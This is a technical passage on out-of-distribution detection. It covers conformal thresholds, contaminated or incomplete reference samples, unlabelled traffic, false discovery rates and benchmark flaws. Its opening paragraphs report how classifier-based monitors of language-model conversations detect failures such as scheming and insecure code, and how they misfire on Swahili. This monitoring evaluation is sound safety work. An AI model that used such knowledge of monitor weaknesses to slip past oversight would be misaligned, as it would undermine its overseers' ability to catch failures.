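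An ensemble of five classifiers averaged 37.1%, slightly less than a single classifier, because the five gave nearly the same answers. Larger models helped, but less than adding detectors did. A Qwen2.5 classifier with 1.5 billion parameters and both detectors averaged 36.7%, while a classifier with 32 billion parameters and no detectors averaged 36.0%. When a Gemma classifier was also trained on the other six types of failure, its detection of scheming rose from 37% to 82%, but its detection of insecure code reached only 2%.

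OOD detectors also flag harmless novelty. Feng and colleagues translated 500 safe conversations into Swahili. The classifier alone flagged none of them. It flagged 10.9% when combined with perplexity and 98.4% when combined with Mahalanobis distance instead, although the threshold allowed only 1% false alarms on familiar conversations. These flags are correct if the goal is to detect departures from the training data, but a service with Swahili-speaking customers could not use a detector that flags nearly all their safe conversations.

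Adding 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the detector's reference data cut the rate to 7.6%, and the average detection rate stayed at 44.8%. The added examples stretch the covariance towards the new kind of input, much as contamination does, but here the developer wants that effect. They may also make harmful Swahili conversations look more familiar, which the seven failure sets do not test. A deployer has to collect examples of each harmless kind of input separately. Reviewing alarms can reveal these kinds, but the deployer will usually learn of one only after the monitor has begun to flag it.

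## Setting the alarm threshold with an imperfect reference sample

A score ranks inputs, but raising an alarm also requires a threshold. The typicality test uses a bootstrap to set its threshold for batches. A simpler method for single inputs works with any score and guarantees a false-alarm rate if the reference sample is a fair sample of the training distribution P. Foreign inputs in the sample mostly lead to missed detections, and gaps in it mostly lead to false alarms.

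### Ranking a new score among the old ones

Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, study a method that ranks the new score among n reference scores. With higher scores meaning more foreign, the *conformal p-value* of an input x is

p(x) = (1 + number of reference scores ≥ S(x)) / (n + 1)

If four of 999 reference scores are at least as high as the new one, the p-value is 5/1,000, or 0.005. The detector flags x if p(x) ≤ α, where α is the target false-alarm rate. For any x drawn from P,

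Pr(p(x) ≤ α) ≤ α

The one assumption is *exchangeability*, which means that if x is familiar, every ordering of the n + 1 inputs is equally likely. The score of a familiar x is therefore equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000, so it is among the ten highest 1% of the time. Independent draws from P are exchangeable. The user must also fit the score without the reference inputs.

This argument does not require a good score. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) points out that a weak scoring rule can still give valid p-values, but they will lead to few discoveries.

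The guarantee also holds only on average over possible reference samples, and most users have just one. With n = 999 and a target of 1%, the detector flags inputs that score above the tenth-highest reference score. Across samples, the share of P above that score follows a Beta(10, 990) distribution, with a mean of 1% and a standard deviation of 0.31 percentage points. About 7% of samples give a false-alarm rate above 1.5%. With 99 reference inputs, the threshold is the highest score, and the rate exceeds 2% in 13.5% of samples.

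A user who wants more certainty about the false-alarm rate can raise the threshold. With 999 reference inputs, flagging only scores above the sixth-highest keeps the rate at or below 1% in more than 90% of reference samples and lowers the average rate to 0.6%. Bates and colleagues construct adjusted p-values that give this kind of assurance at every threshold at once. With 1,000 reference inputs and 90% confidence, the adjustment raises a p-value of 0.025 to 0.038.

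With n reference inputs, a conformal p-value cannot be smaller than 1/(n + 1). For 50 reference inputs the minimum is about 0.02, so a detector with a target false-alarm rate of 1% never raises an alarm, however strange the input.

### Foreign inputs in the sample

Suppose that 20 of the 999 reference inputs, or 2%, are foreign and score higher than every familiar input. The threshold, which is the tenth-highest score, is then the score of a foreign input. A new input of the same foreign kind is equally likely to rank anywhere among those 20, so it exceeds the threshold with probability 10/21. The detector therefore misses about half of these inputs, all of which it would have caught with a clean sample, and it raises almost no false alarms. At a target of 5%, the same contamination would not reduce detection, because the threshold would fall among the familiar scores.

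Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, prove a bound for n₀ familiar and n₁ foreign reference inputs:

Pr(p(x) ≤ α) ≤ α − (n₁/(n₀ + 1)) · (1 − α − F₁)

Here x is familiar and F₁ is the expected share of the foreign reference scores at or below the threshold. In the example, F₁ is 11/20, so the bound is 0.1%. Contamination makes the detector too cautious whenever F₁ is below 1 − α, which only requires foreign inputs to exceed the threshold more often than the target rate α.

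Some scores fail even that test, as density does with house numbers. *Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches* (2026) warns that false alarms can exceed the target if the contamination is adversarial, scores low or enters the data used to train the score. But the excess is small if the user fits the score on separate data. Even if all 20 foreign inputs score below every familiar one, the threshold is the tenth-highest of 979 familiar scores, and the average false-alarm rate is 10/980, or 1.02%. In general, for a target rate α and a foreign share ε, the average rate is at most about α/(1 − ε). *Split Conformal Interval Length under Huber Contamination* (2026) cites the matching correction of aiming for α(1 − ε) instead of α.

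Contamination therefore mainly causes missed detections, and the obvious remedy is to clean the sample. Bashari and colleagues tested several ways to do this on three tabular datasets and six image tasks. In the image tasks, the familiar images came from CIFAR-10 and the foreign ones from six other collections. The researchers contaminated the training set and the reference set at the same rate and averaged the results over 100 random splits. The table gives their image results at a target of 1%, with detection rates relative to those obtained with the uncleaned sample.

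| Treatment of the reference sample | False alarms, 1% foreign | False alarms, 5% foreign | Relative detection, 1% foreign | Relative detection, 5% foreign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8% | 0.4% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Remove the highest scores | 1.7% | 3.6% | 1.66 | 4.16 |
| Label the 50 highest, remove the foreign ones | 1.0% | 0.8% | 1.17 | 1.79 |
| Label 50 at random, keep only the familiar ones | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 |
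| Remove every foreign input (ideal) | 1.0% | 0.9% | 1.17 | 1.96 |

Removing the highest-scoring inputs without checking them more than tripled the false-alarm rate at 5% contamination, even though the number removed equalled the number of foreign inputs. Some of the removed inputs were unusual but familiar, and without them the threshold was too low. Labelling the 50 highest-scoring inputs and removing only the foreign ones recovered most of the lost detections. Using the 50 labels on a random subset instead produced a clean sample too small to flag anything at a 1% false-alarm rate.

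The proof for the labelling method requires the number of labels to be at most α(n + 1), so 50 labels and a 1% target require at least 4,999 reference inputs. In the experiments, the method still worked with more labels than this limit allows. The method also assumes that someone can tell which inputs are foreign. A radiologist can spot a knee among head scans, but may not know whether a supplier trained its model on scans from a particular machine.

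Wang (2026), in *When Does Trimming Help Conformal Prediction?*, analyses trimming with a second score, separate from the one that sets the threshold. If trimming keeps a share k of the familiar inputs and a share k′ of the foreign ones, the foreign share changes from ε to

εk′ / ((1 − ε)k + εk′)

If 20% of the reference sample is foreign, keeping 95% of the familiar inputs and 10% of the foreign ones reduces the foreign share to 2.6%. Keeping 95% of both leaves the share at 20%.

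Wang's experiments use the same kind of threshold for prediction sets, which should contain the right answer 90% of the time. In a simulation with 20% contamination, the contaminating points had unusually small errors and therefore low scores. Coverage fell to 87.1%, close to the 87.5% that the worst-case formula gives. Trimming raised it to 89.5%, because the contaminating points were easy to recognise. Another experiment used US Census records, with California as the clean data and other states as contamination. Trimming with three common anomaly scores kept about 95% of both groups and changed coverage by at most 0.05 percentage points. Coverage was already near 90%, so this experiment shows that trimming did not separate the states, but it does not show that contamination lowered coverage. Wang also notes that contaminated data alone cannot in general establish the coverage on clean inputs.

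A user with a small clean sample and a larger doubtful one can use both. *General Synthetic-Powered Inference* (2025) combines the two, with about 5% outliers in the larger set, and reports error rates near the target and better detection when the added data are good. Before accepting another hospital's scans, a user could also test whether more than a chosen share of them are contaminated. In simulations, *Conformal Data Contamination Tests for In-distribution Data Acquisition* (2025) found that such tests could be powerful with as few as 20 clean calibration inputs, because most of the evidence comes from a large batch.

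### Familiar inputs that the sample lacks

Gaps in the sample have the opposite effect. Suppose that 3% of P consists of scans of children, the reference sample contains none, and the detector gives all of them high scores. It flags every child and 1% of everyone else, so the false-alarm rate is

0.03 + 0.97 × 0.01 = 3.97%

The detector flags every child's scan, and these scans make up three quarters of its false alarms. Feng and colleagues' monitor flagged Swahili conversations because of a similar gap in its reference sample. If the children's scans had scored low instead, the overall false-alarm rate would have fallen slightly, to 0.97%.

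A gap in the reference sample can raise the false-alarm rate far more than contamination of the same size. If 3% of the sample is foreign inputs, a 1% false-alarm rate can rise to only about 1.03%. If the sample leaves out 3% of P, the rate can rise to nearly 4%, and lowering α does not help much because the missing group still scores above the threshold.

Bad luck cannot plausibly explain a gap that large. The chance that 999 random draws all miss a group that makes up 3% of the distribution is about 6 in 100 trillion. Such a gap comes from the collection process, so a user can look for it by asking which patients, scanners or languages that process excluded.

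Smaller differences between the sample and current inputs also matter. In *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Balachandran (2026) set thresholds on training data in 96 settings covering images, text and documents. At a target of 10%, the false-alarm rate on new in-distribution data averaged 19.4%, compared with 10.0% when thresholds were set on held-out data of the new kind. The old and new data differed mainly in the variance of their features, so shifting the old data to the new mean did not bring the false-alarm rate any closer to the target.

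### Reweighting a biased sample

If the sample contains every part of P but in the wrong proportions, weights can correct it. Let r be the density of the distribution that the reference inputs came from, and let w(x) = p(x)/r(x), with p(x) here the density of P. The weighted p-value, in the form that *Between Resolution Collapse and Variance Inflation* (2026) uses for anomaly detection, is

(w(x) + Σ w(xᵢ) over reference inputs with S(xᵢ) ≥ S(x)) / (w(x) + Σ w(xᵢ) over all reference inputs)

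For example, suppose P is half adults' scans and half children's, but a sample of 1,000 scans has 900 from adults and 100 from children. At some threshold the detector flags 0.5% of the adults' scans and 5.5% of the children's, which is 1% of the sample but 3% of P. If the user weights each child's scan by 0.5/0.1 = 5 and each adult's by 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56, the weighted share above the threshold is 3%. The user can then raise the threshold until that share falls to 1%.

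The calculation needs the ratio p(x)/r(x), which a biased sample alone cannot provide. The user could estimate the ratio with a second, unlabelled sample from P, but may not have one. The user could also get it from a description of the training data that gives the proportion of each group. A model card with patients' ages and scanner types would be enough for weights like those above, if the user's scans were representative within each group. The FDA's summaries show that few suppliers publish even that.

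Reweighting cannot correct for a group missing from the reference sample, because there are no inputs to reweight. Very large weights also make the p-values coarse. If the sample had contained only ten children, each would have a weight of 50, and the smallest possible p-value for a child's scan would be 50/1,050, or 4.8%. The detector could never flag such a scan at a 1% target. *Between Resolution Collapse and Variance Inflation* describes a randomised p-value that removes this minimum, but the alarm then depends partly on a random draw.

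Estimating the ratio introduces further errors. *WATCH* (2025), a method for monitoring deployed models, treats an extreme weighted p-value as evidence of either a real change or a wrong ratio. A foreign input x makes this ambiguity worse, because the estimated ratio is a guess wherever neither sample has data. If the guess is too large, w(x) dominates the formula and the input is not flagged. *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) shows that a bootstrap must re-estimate the weights in every resample, because holding them fixed misstates how much the result varies.

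### Learning from unlabelled traffic

Once a model is in use, its users collect inputs at almost no cost. Nobody has labelled these as familiar or foreign, but they contain information about Q, the distribution of foreign inputs, which no sample from P can supply. The usual model is a mixture:

P_traffic = (1 − π)P + πQ

where π is the foreign share. (The section on likelihood ratios called this share α, which here is the target false-alarm rate.) Dividing the densities by p(x) gives

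p_traffic(x)/p(x) = (1 − π) + π · q(x)/p(x)

The left side increases with the likelihood ratio q(x)/p(x), so a classifier that learns to separate traffic from a clean sample of P ranks inputs in the best possible order without any labelled foreign inputs. In the loaded-die example, if one throw in ten comes from a second die that always lands on six, sixes make up 55% of the traffic instead of 50%, so a six is suspicious. If the second die is fair, sixes make up only 47%, so the other faces are suspicious.

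*Training OOD Detectors in their Natural Habitats* (Katz-Samuels, Nakhleh and colleagues, 2022) turns this into a training method called WOODS. It trains a network to accept as little of the traffic as possible while flagging at most a share α of the clean labelled data and keeping its classification loss low. Since the network has to keep accepting the familiar part of the traffic, it can accept less only by rejecting the foreign part.

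The experiment used one half of CIFAR-100 as clean labelled data and mixed the other half with foreign images, which made up 10% of the traffic. The table gives the share of foreign test images that the detectors missed at a false-alarm rate of 5%.

| Foreign test images | Energy score, no traffic | WOODS, same kind in the traffic | WOODS, random web images in the traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 85.8% | 0.5% | 71.7% |
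| Textures | 79.4% | 17.9% | 61.4% |
| Places | 80.6% | 37.9% | 64.2% |

Traffic helps a lot in detecting kinds of foreign input that have already appeared in it, and modestly in detecting new kinds. Learning is harder when foreign inputs make up less of the traffic. When the traffic and the test both contained random web images, WOODS missed 45.0% of those images when foreign inputs made up 50% of the traffic, and 62.5% when they made up 5%.

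Du, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, split the work into two stages. Their method, SAL, first looks for likely foreign inputs:

1. Train a classifier on the clean labelled data and compute its average loss gradient.
2. For each traffic input, compute the gradient using the classifier's own answer as the label, and subtract that average.
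3. Find the single direction in which these differences are largest overall.
4. Select the inputs that extend furthest in that direction, with a cut-off that, for example, 95% of the clean data fall below.

A second classifier then learns to separate the selected inputs from the clean data. On CIFAR-100, when the traffic and the test contained the same kinds of foreign input, SAL's average miss rate was 1.9%, compared with 7.8% for the best version of WOODS. With textures as the foreign images, the first stage selected 70% of the foreign inputs and 3.7% of the familiar ones, so if 10% of the traffic were foreign, about a third of the selected inputs would be familiar.

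Du and colleagues also bound the errors of both stages, assuming that the classifier can reach a low loss on P and that the traffic differs enough from P. One term in the bound is proportional to 1/(π√n), where π is the foreign share of the traffic and n is the number of clean inputs. If π falls from 10% to 0.1%, keeping this term constant takes 10,000 times as many clean inputs. A hospital that sees one foreign scan in 1,000 should therefore expect its traffic to help much less than these experiments suggest.

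Tuning is another obstacle. Katz-Samuels and colleagues chose the settings for WOODS using validation data that included foreign images, which a user with only unlabelled traffic does not have. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), an independent test on plant disease images, found WOODS considerably more sensitive to its settings than earlier methods.

The mixture model also assumes that the clean sample represents the familiar part of the traffic. If children are common in the traffic but missing from the sample, both methods will learn to flag them, because a foreign kind would show the same pattern.

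### Contamination or change

Balachandran proves that unlabelled traffic cannot settle this question. Suppose that 5% of a hospital's traffic looks just like the most unusual 1% of its familiar scans. The extra scans may be foreign, or the hospital may have begun to treat more patients of a rare but familiar kind. The scores have the same distribution in both cases, so any detector without labels flags the same share β of them. If the scans are familiar, the false-alarm rate is at least

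0.05β + 0.95 × 0.01 × β = 0.0595β

To keep this at or below 1%, β must be at most 17%, so if the scans are foreign, the detector catches at most 17% of them.

Traffic can still help set the threshold. If π is the foreign share of traffic, the share of all traffic flagged is at least (1 − π) times the share of familiar inputs flagged, at any threshold. If the user assumes that at most 5% of traffic is foreign, flagging the top 0.95% of traffic keeps false alarms on current familiar inputs at or below 1%, whatever the foreign inputs look like. This protects against a stale reference sample, but if 5% of traffic really is foreign, the detector can catch at most 0.95/5, or 19%, of it. The approach suits foreign inputs rarer than the target false-alarm rate.

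Balachandran's version estimates the foreign share by comparing the traffic with the old reference scores, and adds a margin for sampling error. At a target of 10%, the false-alarm rate averaged 4.2% and stayed within the target in all 1,695 tests affected by drift. The method made a median of 67% of the detections that a threshold set on clean current data would have made. The margin is a serious drawback at lower targets. With 4,000 traffic inputs and 95% confidence, it is about two percentage points, so at a target of 1% the method would flag nothing.

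Letting a detector update its own examples is riskier. Some detectors keep a memory of inputs they judged foreign and score new inputs against it. If such a detector adds a fixed share of every batch, a batch with no foreign inputs fills the memory with familiar but unusual ones, which makes similar inputs look foreign too. In Balachandran's tests with 1% foreign inputs arriving in bursts, familiar inputs soon made up at least 90% of the memory, and AUROC fell in all 96 settings, by up to 0.41. Judging additions against a fixed reference sample instead of the memory prevented this failure.

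In *ASAT* (2025), experts label some inputs during use, which resolves ambiguity that traffic alone leaves. The method uses these labels to update both the score and the threshold while controlling the false-alarm rate. It assumes that the labels are correct and that conditions stay stable between restarts.

### Rare foreign inputs and many tests

Even when a threshold has exactly the intended false-alarm rate, most of its alarms can be false. Suppose that one input in 1,000 is foreign, and that the detector flags 95% of foreign inputs and 1% of familiar ones. In 100,000 inputs, it would on average correctly flag 95 of the 100 foreign inputs and wrongly flag 999 of the 99,900 familiar ones.

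| | Inputs | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign | 100 | 95 |
| Familiar | 99,900 | 999 |
| Total | 100,000 | 1,094 |

Only 95 of the 1,094 alarms, about 9%, are correct. For half of the alarms to be correct at the same detection rate, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.095%. Conformal p-values can reach that level only with at least 1,052 reference inputs. Keeping the false-alarm rate as steady as in the example with 999 inputs would take more than 10,000.

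A user who cares about wasted reviews can control the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of alarms that are false. For a target rate α, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values of m inputs from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most kα/m, and flags the k inputs with the smallest p-values. Bates and colleagues prove that the procedure works with conformal p-values, even though these all depend on the same reference sample.

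More reference inputs are also needed when foreign inputs are rare. With 1,000 inputs and a target of 10%, a single foreign input needs a p-value of at most 0.0001 to be flagged, which takes 9,999 reference inputs. If ten inputs are foreign and all score above every reference input, 999 reference inputs are enough. In *Full conformal novelty detection*, Lee, Popov and Ren (2025) developed a method for users with little reference data. It does not set part of that data aside for calibration, and they applied it to finding malicious prompts to language models.

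The false discovery rate is also an average, so the share of flagged inputs that are false alarms may be much higher in a given week. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) derives upper bounds on the actual share that hold simultaneously for every number of flagged inputs, so a user can look at the results before deciding how many to flag.

Combining many conformal p-values to test whether a batch contains anything foreign is less safe. Fisher's method, which Bergamin and colleagues used to combine two statistics, assumes independent p-values. If the reference sample happens to have low scores, every input in the batch looks slightly too unusual, and the method treats this shared error as independent evidence from each input. An error in the reference entropy causes the same problem in large batches. Bates and colleagues calculate that, for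 large samples with three times as many new inputs as reference inputs, a test meant to raise false alarms 5% of the time raises them 20.5% of the time. For the unluckiest tenth of reference samples, the rate is at least 72%. Their corrected formula restores the 5% rate on average, but an unlucky sample can still produce a much higher rate.

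## Testing a detector when the inputs to come are unknown

Researchers usually test an OOD detector on public datasets. They treat one, such as ImageNet, as the training distribution P and several others as OOD, score held-out images from each, and report the AUROC. Paplhám and colleagues describe this as an ordinary two-class problem in which samples of both classes are available. But a user about to deploy a detector has at best a sample of P, and the OOD images in a benchmark reflect what its builders thought to include.

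AUROC also leaves out the threshold. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that learn by trial and error, reports that a detector may separate normal from anomalous scores well and still be slow to cross the threshold it would use in practice. Papers that report results at a single threshold often call the result "FPR95", but the name covers two measures. Image papers usually mean the share of anomalies missed when the threshold accepts 95% of familiar inputs. *OOD-RL-Bench* means the share of normal inputs flagged when the threshold catches 95% of anomalies, which nobody could set without seeing the anomalies first.

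A detector with a good AUROC can still raise too many false alarms to be usable. *Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability* (2026) tested detectors of unusual events in surveillance video. At the threshold that caught 90% of anomalous frames, the median was about 31,900 false alarms an hour, or nearly nine frames in ten at ten frames a second. Merging neighbouring frames would reduce the number of separate alerts, but a guard would still have to watch almost all the footage. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Continual Learning*, Gupta, Balia and colleagues (2025) criticise an earlier benchmark for using as many foreign inputs as familiar ones. An equal mix makes the share of correct alarms look higher than it would be when foreign inputs are rare.

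### Foreign images that were not foreign

For years, many of the supposedly out-of-distribution (OOD) images in ImageNet benchmarks showed ImageNet classes. For *In or Out?*, Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) inspected 400 random images from each of the common OOD sets. They found objects from ImageNet classes in 59.5% of the images from Places, 57.0% from Species and 41.6% from SSB-Hard. Some sets included an ImageNet class under another name, such as "hayfield" for "hay". In other images, an object from an ImageNet class appeared in the background.

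When a test image labelled unfamiliar contains a familiar object, a detector that rightly accepts it is scored as having missed it. On Species, even a perfect detector that accepts 95% of familiar images would appear to miss about 54% of the images labelled unfamiliar. This labelling error also penalises better networks more. One strong network confidently recognised the oranges behind a flying fox, which counted as a miss, while a weaker network recognised nothing and was scored as correct. On all four sets compared, removing the familiar images improved the scores of Mahalanobis distance more than those of softmax confidence.

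Bitterwolf and colleagues built NINCO as a replacement, with 5,879 hand-checked images in 64 classes. They recommend reporting results for each class separately, because averages hide severe failures. Their best detector missed 98% of Galápagos fur seals, which the network often classified as sea lions, and 84% of doughnuts, which it classified as bagels.

They also added 17 sets of simple synthetic images as "unit tests", and counted a test as failed if the detector missed more than 10% of its images. With a ConvNeXt network, Mahalanobis distance accepted every black, white and grey image, while softmax confidence caught them all. A user could run these tests without any foreign data, and a failed camera might actually send a black image.

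A later benchmark, ImageNet-OOD, contains 31,807 hand-checked images from 637 classes, according to *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025). But both it and NINCO take images from outside ImageNet's validation set, so a detector might respond to differences in how people collected the images. Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) avoided this in *Fi-ImageNet-1k* by searching the validation set itself for images with wrong labels. They found 655 that belong to no ImageNet class.

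The best of 21 detectors on each benchmark, all tested with the same classifier, missed 65.0% of the new images, compared with 16.9% of NINCO and 18.8% of ImageNet-OOD. Sampling error cannot explain the gap, since the standard error of a miss rate from 655 images is at most 1/(2√655), or about two percentage points. The shared origin probably explains only part of the gap, because people had already mistaken these images for ImageNet classes, and more than half show a close relative of the labelled class.

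In one experiment, detection depended heavily on knowing Q. Some models compare an image with written labels, so a user can add the names of possible foreign classes. The best of these models missed 6.0% of the 655 images when it was given the correct foreign names, and 51.3% when it was given names that a language model had guessed. The model's features were good enough to separate the images, but a user would not have the right list of names.

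Images with clean labels may still have been in the pretraining data, and Li and colleagues found that this can inflate AUROC. The effect evidently varies, because Bitterwolf and colleagues found no substantial benefit on NINCO classes that overlapped with pretraining classes. Researchers can avoid the problem by restricting the training data, as Feng and colleagues did for their monitors. The next study did this too, using only networks trained on ImageNet.

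### One architecture, 56 ways to train it

Researchers often develop detectors on one standard network, ResNet-50 with its original training recipe. *One Model, Many Behaviors* varied the recipe while keeping the architecture and training images fixed. It tested 21 detectors on 56 versions of the network, using eight OOD sets that ranged from images close to ImageNet to handwritten digits and synthetic unit tests.

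Accuracy hardly predicted detection. Across all networks, the rank correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.04. It was 0.38 among networks up to the original recipe's accuracy of 76.2%, most of which had been trained to resist deliberately altered images, which lowers accuracy. Above 76.2% it was −0.08, too weak to say that accuracy generally harms detection, but some training recipes did harm it badly. The most accurate network, at 80.9%, had an average AUROC of 0.743, while one at 77.6% reached 0.897.

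The study also split the variation in AUROC by source:

| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Kind of OOD set | 34% |
| Particular pairing of recipe and detector | 21% |
| Recipe alone | 10% |
| Detector alone | 7% |

Smaller interactions and unexplained variation make up the rest. Choosing a detector that suits the network therefore matters more than choosing one that performs well on average. When the researchers left out the OOD sets closest to ImageNet, on which every method struggles, the pairing of detector and network accounted for about a third of the variation.

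ReAct, which clips unusually large feature values before computing the energy score, can fail when paired with some training recipes. Its miss rate was 17% with the original recipe, but rose to 40% with a recipe that blends pairs of training images, 59% with one that pastes patches of one image into another, and 89% with one that combines both with further techniques. These recipes compress the features and change the pattern of large values that ReAct relies on.

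SCALE had the best average rank, 5.15 out of 21, but like ReAct, it did best or nearly best on the original recipe. Such methods may be overfitted to the network their developers used. GRAM, which uses statistics from many layers, lost only 1.7 percentage points of AUROC on average when the recipe changed.

The paper recommends methods based on distances or feature statistics for networks trained with modern recipes. This advice is harder to follow when P is only partly known, because the more stable methods need in-distribution inputs to compute their reference statistics. A supplier also may not disclose its training recipe, in which case the user cannot tell which published ranking applies.

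Results also depended on which familiar images the test included. Softmax confidence had an AUROC of 0.907 when separating foreign images from correctly classified familiar ones, but only 0.677 when the familiar ones were misclassified. GRAM scored 0.897 in both cases, and was at chance in telling correct from incorrect predictions. A test set of easy familiar images would therefore inflate the score of softmax confidence.

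### Tuning without foreign examples

The 56-model study tuned each detector's settings on validation data that included OOD images, which is normal in benchmarks but seldom possible in practice. *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data* (Mondal, Xie and colleagues, 2026) shows that changing the tuning set can change which detector performs best.

They compared three substitutes for real foreign data: images of random noise, familiar images with small changes designed to mislead the network, and familiar classes held out of training. The table gives AUROCs on real foreign images after tuning on each substitute. VRA, which has three settings, and PLF, which has seven, both reshape the network's features before scoring them.

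| Detector | Familiar images | Foreign images | Tuned on noise | Tuned on altered images | Tuned on held-out classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours (one setting) | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.896 | 0.896 | 0.896 |
| Nearest neighbours (one setting) | ImageNet | Plants | 0.638 | 0.864 | 0.860 |
| VRA (three settings) | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.718 | 0.857 | 0.862 |
| PLF (seven settings) | CIFAR-100 | Handwritten digits | 0.518 | 0.766 | 0.787 |
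| PLF (seven settings) | ImageNet | Textures | 0.954 | 0.902 | 0.903 |

The second row shows that even a single setting can matter a great deal. Noise is a poor guide in three of the five rows but the best guide in the last.

Mondal and colleagues propose the third option, which works as follows:

1. Choose some classes at random and train a new copy of the network without them.
2. Treat the missing classes as foreign and the others as familiar.
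3. Repeat with other random choices, and find the settings that give the best average AUROC across all the copies.
4. Do this for several numbers of held-out classes, and keep the number that works best on freshly drawn samples.
5. Use the resulting settings with the original network, which learnt all the classes.

Held-out classes gave the best result in 22 of 27 comparisons for PLF, but in only 4 for ASH, which has one setting. The advantage seems to apply mainly to detectors with many settings, which can overfit to noise or to altered images.

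They also compared tuning on held-out classes with tuning on the data that a standard benchmark supplies. Held-out classes did better in 16 of 40 comparisons, and most differences were small. On the two ImageNet tasks, held-out classes did better in 8 of 10 comparisons on foreign images close to ImageNet and worse in all 10 on more distant ones. This makes sense, since a held-out ImageNet class looks much like the rest of ImageNet. The results on distant images may also reflect an unfair advantage for the benchmark, whose tuning images for these tasks come from the same collection as one of the distant test sets.

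The main drawback is the retraining: for CIFAR-10, the method required training 50 networks. Someone with only a supplier's finished model can't remove a class from its training, but they can still leave part of their own reference sample out of the detector.

### Holding out whole sources

A random split of the reference sample tests the detector only on kinds of input it has already seen. Holding out an entire hospital, scanner or patient group for testing is closer to what happens when a new kind of input arrives. *Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability* shows how much the result can change, using the error rate at the threshold where misses and false alarms are equally common. This rate averaged 0.349 when the training and test video came from the same dataset, and 0.502, no better than guessing, when the test video came from other datasets.

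A test on these lines has six steps:

1. List the sources in the reference sample and leave one out.
2. Fit the detector on the others. If it has settings to tune, hold out a second source for that purpose, so that the test source plays no part in the choice.
3. Set the threshold on separate inputs from the remaining sources, and do not change it afterwards.
4. Count the flags among fresh familiar inputs and among inputs from the missing source. Compare inputs of similar brightness, length or file size, since a score may respond to nothing else, as several language-model scores did with length.
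5. Check the model's accuracy on the missing source. If it is as good as usual, report the flags as harmless novelty, separately from useful detections.
6. Repeat for every source, run some unit tests, and list the shifts that nobody tried.

Suppose a hospital group uses a supplier's software to find brain bleeds and has 1,000 labelled scans from each of four sites. It divides each site's scans by patient, using 400 to fit the detector, 300 to set the threshold and 300 to test. It fixes the detector's settings in advance. In each round, it sets the threshold using the 300 scans reserved for this at each of three sites, 900 in total. At a target of 1%, the detector flags scores above the ninth-highest of these. The results below are invented.

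| Site left out | Familiar scans flagged, of 900 | Left-out scans flagged, of 300 | Software correct on left-out scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| City hospital | 10 | 4 | 94% |
| District hospital | 8 | 6 | 95% |
| Outpatient centre | 9 | 120 | 94% |
| Children's hospital | 9 | 90 | 78% |

Pooling the four sites would give a "detection rate" of 18%, which means very little because it counts scans that don't need to be flagged. The detector rarely flags scans from the first two sites, and the software reads those scans well.

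The outpatient centre has a newer scanner that produces brighter images. Of its 300 scans, 240 are bright, compared with 16 of the 900 familiar ones. The detector flags half of the bright scans in each group (120 of 240 and 8 of 16), so it seems to respond to brightness and not to anything else about the site, though 16 scans are too few to be sure. Since the software is as accurate there as elsewhere, the 120 flagged scans are novel but harmless. The group could add some of the centre's scans to the reference sample, then test again on others.

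The children's scans are no brighter than the rest, and the software gets 66 of them wrong. If 40 of those errors are among the 90 flagged scans, the detector is useful but misses the other 26. Lowering the threshold until the detector caught them would make the result look better, but the group could not have known where to set that threshold before seeing the children's scans.

Even if the group does all this correctly, leaving a site out makes it new to the detector but not necessarily to the software, because the supplier may have trained the software on children's scans or on scans from the same type of scanner. Only someone who can retrain the software can test how the detector handles scans that are new to the software.

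The other limit is the number of sites. With 300 scans, the standard error of the 30% figure for the children's scans is under three percentage points, but this measures uncertainty about only one hospital. If a fifth site were as likely as any of the four to be the hardest, the detector would have a one-in-five chance of flagging its scans less often than those of any tested site, no matter how many scans came from the original four.

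The group's record should therefore name what the test left out. For example, it might state that the test covered four sites, one change each of scanner and age group, and black and white images, but not scans of other body parts, metal implants, patient movement or updates to the scanner's software. Someone who later sees an implant on a scan would know that a low score is not evidence that the detector can handle it.
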